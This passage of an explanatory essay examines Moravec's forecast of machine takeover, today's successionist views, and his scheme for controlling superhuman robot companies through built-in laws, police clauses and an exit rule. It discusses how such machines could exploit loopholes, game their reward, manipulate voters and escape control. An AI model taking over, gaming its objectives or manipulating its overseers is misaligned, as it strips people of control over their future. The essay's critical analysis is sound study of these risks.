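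In 1999 Moravec also said what would count against his view. If computers had enough power to match the whole brain and robots still lacked some human or animal skill, brains would have to have something that computers lack, and finding it would be a fascinating scientific problem. By his own estimate, affordable hardware reached that point only around 2025, so the test has barely started. If robots still can't do housework, it may also be because Sandberg was right about the retina and matching the brain takes a hundred times more computing power than Moravec estimated. At one doubling every two years, that would add about thirteen years to his forecast.

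## Why did Moravec expect robots to replace people, and why did he approve?

Moravec forecast that intelligent machines would take over civilisation because they would outcompete people. He also thought people should welcome this, because he saw the machines as humanity's children. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec bluntly described a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Kirkus Reviews (1988) missed this, saying that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had opted for symbiosis. The reviewer was probably thinking of the book's many devices for improving human life, such as glasses that stop their wearer from getting lost. Moravec was enthusiastic about these, but he didn't expect them to keep people in charge.

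### The genetic takeover

Moravec took the idea of a genetic takeover from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things to reproduce and evolve on Earth were clay crystals. In his theory, some crystals came to produce organic molecules, which helped the crystals multiply. These molecules eventually became able to copy themselves without the clay, and they replaced it because they carried inherited information much better. Moravec thought that culture was about to replace DNA in the same way.

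In *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) explained how culture overtook biological evolution. Natural selection requires a new body for every experiment, while an animal that can learn may try something, fail and then change its behaviour. Once animals could teach each other, by example and later through language, knowledge built up outside the genes. Foresight then let people reject bad ideas without trying them, and printing and computers spread good ones faster. By the twentieth century, engineers were rediscovering in years techniques that biological evolution had taken millions of years to produce.

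Culture has always needed people, though, because somebody has to read the books and run the factories. Moravec argued that this need is temporary:

- Every year machines do more of the work of maintaining and extending culture.
- At some point they will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
- Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next, without human bodies or human genes.

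At that point, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

This shows only that civilisation could continue without people. Machines that don't need us might still keep us around or stay under our direction. In Cairns-Smith's theory, the clay disappeared because organic molecules did the same job better. Moravec therefore also needed a reason why machines would compete with people and win, which he found in business.

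### Competition between companies

Moravec gave his reason most directly in the panel discussion at VISION-21, which NASA printed in the proceedings. Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, asked what purpose in life computers would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec said they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out that Moravec hadn't said they would compete against us, and Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

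Moravec expected existing companies to automate until nobody worked in them, from the president to the sales force. Taxes on the companies would support people in a kind of retirement. At first the companies would compete for people's money, because they would need it to buy land and raw materials. Later they would compete for unclaimed territory, probably in space, and dealing with people would become a tiny part of their activity.

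Myron Krueger, the virtual reality researcher, asked why the machines would have to compete. He said companies were already so entangled that he couldn't think of two with a purely hostile relationship. Moravec agreed that in a closed market, where one company can only gain what another loses, restraint of trade may suit everybody. But he thought that on a frontier, a company that expanded faster than the others would come to dominate. Krueger objected that computers have no drive to reproduce. He suspected they would all cooperate, and would stagnate unless someone programmed them to compete. Moravec answered that evolution works on companies whatever drives their computers have, as long as the companies vary somewhat, and random numbers could supply that variation. Vinge added that the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive to make them competitive.

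Moravec was right that drives don't matter much here. If two automated companies have unlimited room and one grows by 5 percent a year and the other by 6 percent, after 500 years the faster one will be more than a hundred times the size of the slower one, even if it never tried to beat anybody. But this happens only if the difference in growth lasts for centuries and nobody can stop the faster company. Machines that had agreed to limit their growth, and could enforce the agreement, would behave more as Krueger expected. The calculation also shows only who ends up with most of the territory, and people don't lose what they already have until the room runs out.

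Vinge raised another doubt on the panel. Bacteria swap genes, so a useful trait can spread through a whole population without the strain that first had it driving out the rest. Machines could share discoveries in the same way, and competition between them might then be very different from competition between animals.

Moravec expected the room for expansion to run out. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that companies would move their research to asteroids, where energy is cheap and taxes are low. If a parent company on Earth failed, its space division would have to support itself. People who wanted to become powerful robots would also have to leave Earth. He called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans. Nobody would supervise them, and they could redesign themselves as they liked. They would settle most conflicts by deals or mergers, because they could foresee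 the result of a fight. But an Ex that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and another would reorganise its matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late.

The people who stayed behind would not be safe either. In *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* profile of Moravec, Platt (1995) asked him what would happen once unsupervised machines had used up the material around them. Moravec described a glowing region of dense machine activity expanding towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

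### Matter into computation

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay that NASA also included in the VISION-21 proceedings, followed this competition to its end. When there is no free territory left, a machine can only grow by making better use of the matter it already has. Smaller and more efficient parts leave more matter for thinking. Moravec expected this to continue until "every bit of activity is a meaningful computation" and the inhabited universe had become a cyberspace. He estimated how much would fit into it:

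- A human mind takes less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a simulated body and surroundings take a thousand times more, which makes about 10¹⁸ bits per person.
- A city of a million people then takes 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every 100 atoms store one bit, it can hold 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ cities.
- With 10²² stars in the visible universe, there is room for 10⁵² cities. (Moravec wrote 10⁵¹, apparently a slip, since his own figures were 10⁴¹ cities per galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies.)

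Moravec considered 100 atoms per bit conservative. A calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggests that something with the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom could in principle store about a megabyte.

Uploaded people could live there, but Moravec thought they would do badly. He imagined an economy in which programs trade their work for memory and computing time. A human mind would need a simulated body to stay sane, and would need to see other programs as animals or demons and accounting entries as coins. He compared such a person to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The simulation would cost money, so people would be tempted to economise. They might first drop the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and finally replace their innermost thought processes with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec admitted that the result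 "could in no sense be considered any longer human". A few people might still make a living from art with a human flavour.

Moravec ended *Robot* in the same place. According to the synopsis on his website, robots sweep through space in the sixth chapter and disappear into "increasingly pure thinking stuff". In the seventh, a "Mind Fire" burns across the universe, and purposes and interpretations come to matter more than physical law. He called extrapolation, analogy and the other available tools for seeing that far ahead totally inadequate.

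All this computation might not be meaningful. Competition favours whatever thinking helps a machine keep its matter or take someone else's. That could include science and art, but it could also be mostly spying, guarding and bluffing. Moravec assumed that the winners would have rich and interesting minds, but the competition he described doesn't guarantee it.

### Machines as children

In the same synopsis, Moravec acknowledged that robots could displace people "from existence" rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it did many others because he thought of the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He believed that, like children, they would be humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

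He also had a low opinion of human life as it is. He told Platt that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. He thought their Stone Age brains were suited to villages of about 200 friends and relatives, not to cities of millions of strangers. He asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He also expected that biological humans would sooner or later face something they could not survive, such as a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the sun.

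This is comforting only if descent through culture counts for as much as descent through genes, which seems fairly plausible. Adopted children are their parents' children, and teachers can feel that a student carries on their work. Moravec also thought ordinary reproduction preserved the wrong part of a person. A person's genes usually survive in relatives, but most of what the person has learnt is lost at death. A machine that had learnt from people would preserve some of it.

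But being replaced by machines differs from being outlived by children. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, whereas humanity has no fixed lifespan. Moravec could answer that some disaster will eventually destroy humanity, but that is a reason to have machines that can survive the disaster in addition to people, not a reason for people to leave earlier. People also don't usually expect their parents to bow out once they have stopped being useful. Moravec seems to have felt this himself, since he wanted humanity to have a long and comfortable retirement first.

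### Would the machines share human values?

The comparison with children also depends on the machines carrying on what people care about. Moravec expected them to, partly because the early robots would learn everything they knew from people. He told Platt that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours".

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* he added reasons why decency might last after people had lost control. A human can maintain personal relationships with about 200 others, but a superintelligence could remember the conduct of billions, as credit bureaus do, so cheats would run out of partners. He also expected the Exes to be cautious about changing their basic principles, because even a superintelligence can't foresee the long-term effects. An Ex might therefore divide its mind into a detailed design, which it constantly revises, and a constitution, which it rarely changes and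 deliberately does not question. Ex-companies would keep much of the corporate law that people had built into them, and ex-humans would remain decent, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath.

Later in the same article he undermined much of this. An Ex would occasionally alter its constitution, by accident or after long study, or adopt part of another's. Constitutions that worked well would slowly spread, and bad ones would die out. Moravec said these constitutions would be both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world. But if they evolve like DNA, they will come to contain whatever helps their owners survive and grow. Honesty might last, because it benefits parties who deal with each other repeatedly, but kindness towards people probably would not, because people would have nothing left to trade. Moravec also expected the laws people had built in to lose significance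 as the Exes altered themselves without human voters to direct them.

So Moravec's forecast makes his approval harder to defend. If competition in space is as fierce as he expected, the winners will have the values that competition rewards, and any resemblance to human values will be partly luck. If the machines' inherited values are stable enough that they are recognisably our heirs, those values might also stop them from taking over Earth, and then people would not be replaced. Human values drift too, as Moravec could have replied, and a medieval peasant would be appalled by many of ours. But people in every century have had much the same bodies and emotions, which has limited the drift, and machines that redesign themselves would not have that limit.

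Perhaps Moravec would have approved even if the machines didn't share human values. He told Platt that there would be "far more interesting stories" than those about human relationships, and that working towards expanded possibilities was the best use of his time. At the end of *Mind Children* he compared evolution to Richard Dawkins's blind watchmaker and argued that people should guide the watchmaker towards better vision. He seems to have valued the growth of intelligence wherever it happened. If so, describing the machines as children made the prospect friendlier but wasn't his main reason for approving. Anyone who cares more about particular people than about intelligence in general would need a different reason to approve.

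### Would an uploaded person survive?

Moravec wanted to include living people. In *After Life* he complained that a long life would lose its point if he had to spend it "staring stupidly" at machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough, because even the best engineered human would be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. That human would also think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second, when computer components already switched billions of times a second. Moravec called such a person "just a second-rate kind of robot" and concluded that people would have to become software to keep up.

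Moravec could recommend this because of a view he called pattern identity. On this view, a person is the pattern of activity in a brain and body, and anything that preserves the pattern preserves the person, even in a different material. He called the opposing view body identity. On that view, a person is made of particular living matter and cannot outlast it.

Moravec had argued since high school that a person's identity lies in a pattern rather than in the tissue that carries it. He asked another student to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, and to say when the person would stop being human. He made the same point with the example of a robot surgeon that replaces a brain with a simulation layer by layer. The patient can press a button to switch each layer between living tissue and simulation, and the surgeon removes the tissue only when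 the patient is satisfied that there is no difference.

This argument is less conclusive than it looks. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Similarly, the patient might not survive the operation even if no single step is fatal. The button doesn't settle the matter either, because if Searle is right, the patient could lose consciousness during the operation and still report no difference.

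Copying makes it harder to believe that the patient survives. Moravec was happy for uploaded people to make backups and run several versions of themselves at once. But if the surgeon scanned the brain without damaging it and started the simulation in another room, the patient would wake up in the old body and learn that a copy was doing well next door. Most people in that position would not agree to die on the grounds that they had already survived. Yet the copy would be exactly the same if the surgeon had removed the brain. We don't notice this problem in the layer-by-layer version because there are never two complete patients to compare.

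One reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future continues your memories and character in the right way, rather than strict identity. Two people could do this at once. Moravec's uploading might then be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the copy isn't strictly you. Parfit's position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the belief that identity matters, which most people hold strongly. No experiment could show whether he was right, since the copy would report having survived either way.

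Even if Moravec was right that a person is a pattern, the person ends when the pattern has changed beyond recognition, and that might not take long. He wrote that an uploaded person who thinks a thousand times faster would need a bigger memory and have to become harder to bore, because a month would feel like most of a century. People would merge memories with their own copies and later with each other. In the long run "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and ideas such as life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. Moravec accepted that a mind hoping for immortality would have to keep adapting from the inside. He could also have replied that adults have little in common with the babies they once were. Still, uploading seems to let people join the machines' civilisation only for a while, before competition turns them into something else.

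Moravec also suggested that the dead might be resurrected, in a sense. Machines interested in their own origins might simulate the human past in such detail that the people in it were alive again. If they did this many times, most lives like ours would take place in simulations, so he thought our own almost certainly does. This isn't much comfort, because he admitted that some of the replays would be "artistically enhanced", so they need not preserve anyone's real pattern. A faithful replay would also repeat history's wars and famines.

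### People who never agreed to it

Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and prominent critic of AI, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt paraphrased him without quotation marks, so the wording may not be Weizenbaum's. Platt didn't give Weizenbaum's reasons, but he may have meant that Moravec, like Hitler, had announced in print that a lesser kind of being would have to make way for a greater one. The comparison is unfair in at least one respect, since Moravec wished nobody any harm and wanted people to live out their lives in luxury. But Moravec did rank beings by their abilities and welcome the disappearance of the less able, and Weizenbaum could have found this dangerous without thinking him malicious. Penrose had used the word "horrific" twice in his review of *Mind Children*. Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes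 of other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant it as praise.

Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want this kind of progress. Moravec answered, a little impatiently, that "they'll get used to it" and would enjoy the wealth. He also said the market would give everyone a choice, starting with whether to buy a cleaning robot. Later they could choose one that learns, then one that seems conscious and has their interests at heart, and finally an intelligent one that explains why something they want isn't good for them. He thought people would choose the upgrade each time.

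Moravec may have been right about the sales, but people who buy a robot vacuum cleaner haven't thereby agreed to the end of humanity. Those who never buy a robot would face the same future as everyone else, and the wild machines he expected to arrive from space would not be for sale. Eventually, people would also be taking advice from the robots they already owned on whether to buy the next one. Moravec did want to reserve Earth for those who chose to stay human and send the others away, but he didn't expect that arrangement to last.

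Carol Stoker, the Mars researcher, had raised a similar point at VISION-21. When Landis asked how to get from where we are to where we want to be, she asked, "where do we want to be?" and wondered whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business in fifty years. Krueger and Moravec described how people would cope with that future without saying why they should want it. Krueger said that people would always invent new tasks for themselves, and that they had not minded much when oxen turned out to be stronger or calculators better at sums. He added that people were competing to reach the future she didn't want. Moravec said that robots might give people back the leisure of hunter-gatherers. When Stoker asked what infinite free time would be like if machines were more intelligent than people in everything, he said that the machines would just become part of the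 landscape.

### Who defends succession now?

Some prominent people in AI still hold views like Moravec's, and critics have begun to call them successionists. The best known is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. He received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025.

Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk that Sutton gave in Toronto in 2023. Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He suggested that some of them might be more like citizens than tools, though not things like self-driving cars. He thought they might eventually become our "successors", and that people should not resist this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke with him, agreed on many points and said that smarter beings had virtually never exterminated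 less smart ones. This is hard to accept, because people have wiped out a great many species, mostly without intending to, by hunting them for food or taking their land. Moravec expected machines to do something close to this to us.

In 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps for why succession is inevitable:

- No government or organisation runs the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
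- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that either AI systems or people augmented by AI would succeed us. Like Moravec, he assumed that nobody could stop this. The last step of his argument is probably the weakest. It fits the history of humans and other animals, but the cleverest people don't generally hold the most power, because institutions and numbers also matter. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more.

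Sutton is more careful than Moravec about whether the machines are our children. He told Patel that people can choose to regard them as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. This is easier to defend, but it means kinship is no longer a reason to approve, since someone who chooses to be horrified hasn't made a mistake. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument and still didn't find it reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He thought people should teach AI, as they teach their children, to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel said that there probably aren't, but that parents manage to bring up their children without them.

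Sutton also disagrees with Moravec about evolution. He sees AI as the beginning of an age of design, in which intelligent machines design other machines instead of reproducing. Moravec agreed that machines would design their successors, but he expected Darwinian selection to decide which designs lasted. If Sutton is right and selection matters less, somebody could choose the machines' values, and the machines might keep them. That would remove one of the main problems with Moravec's view and make Patel's proposal more urgent.

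Today's language programs are children of human culture in the sense that they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But Sutton's talk abstract, *The future of AI*, predicted that future systems would learn from their own experience instead and become much more powerful. Such systems would inherit less of our culture. Human children also learn from experience, but they start with human bodies and grow up among people.

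Other defenders have become more visible. A *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Sutton told the newspaper that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that he thought people's disappearance would be acceptable if they really were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. He didn't say how anyone would find out whether they were. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, said that few people hold such beliefs but that those who do are in positions of great influence. He had heard researchers complain that having children makes people too attached to the human species.

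The essay accused these thinkers of believing that might makes right. That is partly fair to Moravec. He told people to bow out when they could no longer contribute, which makes usefulness the test of who should stay, though forecasting that the strongest will win is not the same as approving of it. Today's defenders sometimes set a different test. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella talked to Sutton for a series of interviews about what would make an AI a "worthy successor". Moravec used the same phrase in 1994, though Faggella could easily have thought of it himself. If a successor has to be worthy, people have a reason to refuse one that isn't.

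People would need some way to refuse being replaced. In *AI*, a talk to other researchers, Stuart Russell (2024) mentioned those who would like to replace human beings with intelligent machines. "I disagree, we could take a vote on that," he said. Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary. But he also believes succession will happen whatever people decide, and he didn't explain what would become of someone who refused.

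## How did Moravec propose to keep superhuman robots serving people?

In *The Age of Robots*, which he wrote in 1993 as a chapter of his next book, Moravec proposed a way for humanity to retire comfortably, and he returned to the subject in the fifth chapter of *Robot*. Robots would run companies, taxes on those companies would support everyone, and laws built into the robots' motives would keep the companies obedient.

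### Where would people's money come from?

After the industrial revolution, working hours gradually halved, which spread the work among more people and pushed up wages. Moravec thought shortening hours would eventually stop helping, because cheap and capable robots would cut the useful working day to almost nothing. People could still earn a living by amusing each other while robots produced food and goods. But a service economy like this needs customers who earn their money somewhere else. A car worker pays a barber, and the barber spends the money on food. Once robots build the cars, the car worker has no wages to spend, and robots don't buy haircuts. Money would pile up in the robot industries and become scarce everywhere else. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that no human could buy.

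Robin Hanson made an obvious objection in the Extropians Digest (1993), the daily bulletin of an email list for people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human biology. He pointed out that robots have owners, who can spend what the robots earn. Moravec had already allowed for this. He compared the owners to feudal lords, the robots to serfs, and everyone else to the tradesmen who lived by selling to the gentry. He didn't think a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with such an arrangement.

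Hanson replied that people who spread their investments need not become poor when capital becomes more productive than labour. He also doubted that inequality was a good predictor of how much wealth voters would redistribute. In the Extropians Digest of 27 July, Moravec asked what would happen to people who invested badly or had bad luck. If their investments fell to zero and their labour was almost worthless, they would have no way to recover. This is a good reason to want a guaranteed income, but it doesn't answer Hanson's doubt about whether voters would provide one.

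James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should own stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec preferred to extend Social Security, the American public pension, which already transferred money from workers to retired people. He expected general taxes to subsidise it once the baby boomers retired. The government could let this subsidy grow, pay for it with taxes on robot companies, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. He liked calling the payment a pension because it would mark the retirement of "the entire original-model human race".

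By the time he wrote *Robot*, Moravec had another reason to prefer taxes to shares. In *We, robots?*, a review of the book, Dewdney (1999) reported Moravec's prediction that capitalism would end within a century, because companies that wasted resources on paying their owners would lose to companies that didn't. The citizens in Albus's plan would then own stock that paid nothing. A tax avoids this problem if every company has to pay it, but companies can move. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract them with lower rates, and communities that taxed too heavily to lose their revenue and learn to demand less. Lower rates might not hurt people much if robots are productive enough, since a 1 percent tax on an output of $3,000 raises as much as a 30 percent tax on an output of $100.

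There is a bigger problem, which we can see by following $100 around the economy:

- A robot company pays $100 in tax.
- The government pays it to a pensioner.
- The pensioner spends it on the company's products.

The company has its $100 back, but it has given away the products. A single company can still gain by winning customers from its rivals, and Moravec relied on this competition to keep improving the goods. But the companies as a group would be supplying people and getting nothing in return. They would have no economic reason to continue, so the plan works only if people can force them to.

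Moravec was confident that people would enjoy the result. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money paid foreign workers to do the job he was giving to robots, and where most citizens seemed content. He also thought prosperity would remove most causes of aggression. Hanson answered that we are already richer than the ancients could have imagined and still fight. Moravec blamed the fighting on the stress of civilised work, and said tribal villages don't make war in times of plenty.

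### Machines without a vote

Moravec wanted robot companies to have the same status as other companies, which can own property and sign contracts but have no right to life. Competitors or courts can put them out of business. Only people would vote on taxes and laws. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for extending the vote to robots. It would be one of the very few advantages people still had, and they would use it mainly to protect their pensions.

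Moravec thought there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage. It takes force and indoctrination to enslave a human, but a builder can make a robot that enjoys serving. He wrote that evolution had done something similar with the worker castes of social insects and with self-sacrificing mothers. Most people would be appalled if somebody bred humans to enjoy slavery. Moravec thought that robots would have an inner life too, but he didn't explain why it would be all right to do this to them.

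The vote might also be a weaker protection than he hoped. Governments have usually had to listen to people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. In Moravec's future people would supply none of these, and an election would change something only if the machines respected the result. Chesterman (2026), a law professor, suggests that legal personality for superintelligent machines may depend less on how sophisticated they are than on whether humanity can preserve its own "moral and institutional sovereignty". Moravec looked inside the machines for a way to preserve that sovereignty.

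### Laws as motives

Moravec expected a robot company to have the same kind of mind as a fourth-generation robot, with a powerful planner and much simpler programs that score the likely results of each plan as good or bad. The company would pursue whatever scored well, so people would not have to understand or outwit the planner as long as they controlled the scoring.

Moravec proposed to write the law into the scoring programs, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two rules. Moravec wanted to build in perhaps all of corporate law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between the rules. A company with these motives would not want to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay legal.

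The weights are hard to get right. If a delivery company gains 10 points for a fast delivery and loses 4 for speeding, it will speed. Now suppose that injuring someone loses the company a million points, and that every trip has a one in 10,000 chance of an injury. The expected loss is 100 points per trip, so the company won't deliver anything. A human manager would know that lawmakers intended neither result, but the scoring program only calculates points.

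Moravec expected the companies to sometimes find "creative interpretations" of their laws. He thought people would need to tune the laws for a while, correcting them until the machines followed the intended spirit. But tuning works only if somebody can recognise a bad interpretation, and Moravec gave reasons in the same essay to doubt that people could. He wrote that even in second-generation robots, the conditioning programs would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Testing them in real robots would be slow and could endanger people, so he wanted factory supercomputers to test them first in simulation. To test a superhuman company this way, the supercomputer would have to simulate a superhuman mind and everyone it deals with. People could ask other machines to explain what a company was doing, but then they would have to trust those machines.

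He also wrote that a good enough reasoning program would find a solution of whatever "subtlety and deviousness" the problem required, if one existed. He meant this as praise. But a company that wants profit and must obey the text of the law has this sort of problem, and its solutions will include every loophole the lawmakers missed.

The Extropians argued about built-in motives that same week. Steve Witham was thinking of a robot whose owner rewards it by pressing a button, and he worried that the two would become a single system in which the owner was only a small part of the intelligence. Moravec replied that nobody would hold a button, because the reward would come from a program inside the robot. The robot would feel good when its psychology module judged that its owner was happy. Witham's problem remains under this design, since the robot could get its reward by making its owner easier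 to please, or by making the owner look happy to the module.

Peter McCluskey questioned whether a robot would have a separate psychology module at all. In the Extropians Digest of 27 July, he wrote that this was easy to imagine if people designed a mind piece by piece, as classical AI researchers hoped to do. He thought it more likely that the first AIs would be uploaded humans, who would refuse to be slaves, or connectionist systems, which learn by adjusting the links in a large network. He thought servility would be much harder to build into a connectionist system, and he couldn't think how anyone would verify that it had worked. He worried most about machines that harmed people through hostility or through the kind of indifference that people show to ants. His objection still applies to the leading AI programs of 2026, which are networks of this kind and have no part that anyone can identify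 as holding the law.

### Police clauses and anti-trust rules

Moravec accepted that some machines would go wrong anyway, through accidents, unintended interactions between rules, or human malice. So he wanted the built-in law to include police clauses requiring lawful companies to act together against a rogue, first by refusing to do business with it and if necessary by force. Anti-trust clauses would stop companies from colluding and make any company that grew too large split into competitors, so that no single company could overpower the rest.

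When Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with machines that had broken the first set, and that the whole system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said everything would depend on how people built it. He said that crafting the machines and the laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does", and that the best minds of the twenty-first century would work on it. From about 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky called a similar task Friendly AI. In his essay, Moravec described what the laws should achieve but gave no example of one.

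A second set of rules has some use, just as human societies have police for people who break the law. It helps most when failures are independent. If each of three companies has a 1 percent chance of going rogue, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three do so at once is one in a million. But Moravec wanted to give every company the same laws, so a loophole that let one company escape its duties would also exist in the companies that were supposed to stop it. Police clauses would probably work well against a sabotaged factory but badly against a mistake in the law itself.

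The two kinds of clause also conflict, because the police clauses require companies to combine their forces quickly against an enemy and the anti-trust clauses forbid them to combine. Moravec would have needed a rule for distinguishing joint action against a rogue from joint action against the voters, and the companies themselves would be applying it.

### The exit rule

Moravec thought people could become dangerous too. Someone who replaced their body and brain with robotic parts, one piece at a time, could end up as powerful as a robot company without being bound by the laws built into it. If anyone could do this freely, transformed humans might trample the planet, perhaps by accident, so he wanted the companies' laws to limit what powers they could sell to people. He didn't want to ban the transformation altogether, because some people would pursue it secretly, and there could be "very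 ugly confrontations" when others found out.

As a compromise, Moravec proposed letting people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the pension, the vote, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a comfortable home in space and complete freedom there. He thought voters might let an emigrant leave one copy behind, with its mind altered so that it preferred to stay.

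This bargain is clever because it gives ambitious people a legal way to get what they want. But someone has to decide where the broad human limits lie, and each generation of voters would be a little more enhanced than the last. Voters might keep moving the limits until those who stayed differed little from those who left.

### Could the companies steer the voters?

Moravec expected companies to survive by pleasing customers, and so to develop more and more accurate models of human psychology. He conceded that the superintelligences, "just doing their job", would manipulate people with subtle cues and nudges, as adults redirect toddlers. Such manipulation undermines most of the controls he proposed.

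The customers Moravec was writing about are also the voters who set the taxes and adjust the laws. He expected tax to be a company's biggest expense. A company that can persuade people to buy a holiday on Mars can probably persuade them to vote for a lower tax, without breaking a law or wishing anyone harm. Competition gives customers some protection because a rival will point out what's wrong with the holiday, but it protects voters less because every company would like to pay less tax.

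People could add a law against companies influencing elections. But companies learn what people want in order to sell to them, and it would be hard to separate an honest sales pitch from political influence. The line would need tuning, and the people tuning it would be the ones under the companies' influence. A clause that made companies want voters to judge for themselves might help more than a ban. Moravec didn't propose such a clause, and the toddler comparison seems to have charmed him more than it worried him.

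### Tame and wild superintelligences

In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec called machines under human control "tame" and those beyond human constraints "wild". He wrote that if people planned ahead and maintained the relationship, tame superintelligences would support humanity "for a while", just as some grown children can be persuaded to look after their elderly parents. But he thought the future belonged to the wild machines.

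Moravec's own rules would produce wild superintelligences. The taxes would drive research divisions into space, where some would end up unsupervised, and the exit rule would send the most ambitious humans to join them, with money and no laws to obey. While reading *Robot*, Dewdney worried that Moravec, a libertarian in *Mind Children*, had become an authoritarian. He then concluded that all the regulations were ways to move superintelligences off the Earth so that they could evolve freely.

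Moravec thought the wild machines would develop faster because space has fewer restrictions and more competition. The tame ones would have to pay taxes, entertain pensioners and split up whenever they grew too big. Vinge similarly argued that a machine with built-in rules strict enough to be safe would be less capable than one without them. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the defenders would be bound by restrictions that their opponents didn't have.

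Hanson couldn't see why Earth and space should have such different rules. If people could limit machines on Earth, they could do it in the rest of the solar system too. If competition in space would destroy any society that accepted limits, it would eventually do the same on Earth. He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had set one on Earth and the other in space. In Moravec's defense, one planet full of voters is easier to supervise than thousands of asteroids, though this explains only how the difference could arise, not how it could last.

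Some of the danger also looks avoidable. If companies would willingly shut down to obey the law, the law could require a space division to shut down when its parent company fails. Moravec didn't consider this. Such a law wouldn't cover the emigrants, whom he had deliberately exempted from every law, and it wouldn't stop a division that had already rewritten its own motives.

Moravec didn't dispute Hanson's main point. He answered that in the "easiest future" the robots would take over as soon as they could and biology would be "a dead duck". His scheme "holds the fort a little longer", but only within that chapter. To show this, he posted part of the next chapter, in which Earth's "conservative, somewhat backward" defenders are helpless against the machines expanding from space.

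He gave no date for this. In his headings he dated the retirement to around 2050 and the wild expansion to 2100 and beyond, so the arrangement might last for a normal human lifetime. But the tame machines were also supposed to cure every illness, so many of the first pensioners would still be alive when the arrangement ended.

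## What did Vinge mean by the singularity?

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than people. He chose the word because he thought nobody could predict much beyond that event. In his 1993 paper, he called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Fast progress alone would not count. If inventions kept coming but nobody became smarter, he expected more new technology than society would ever properly absorb.

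### The argument of 1993

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that a user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

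Having four routes gave Vinge confidence, since only one has to work. If each had a 30 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 76 percent. But as Vinge noted, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they would tend to fail together. The four routes therefore support his forecast less than they would if they were independent.

Vinge also based his thirty-year forecast on hardware. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge didn't want his own forecast to keep being pushed back in the same way, so he added dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the machines would also need software, and that writing it would probably involve many false starts, so he expected them to become self-aware only once computers were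 substantially more powerful than brains.

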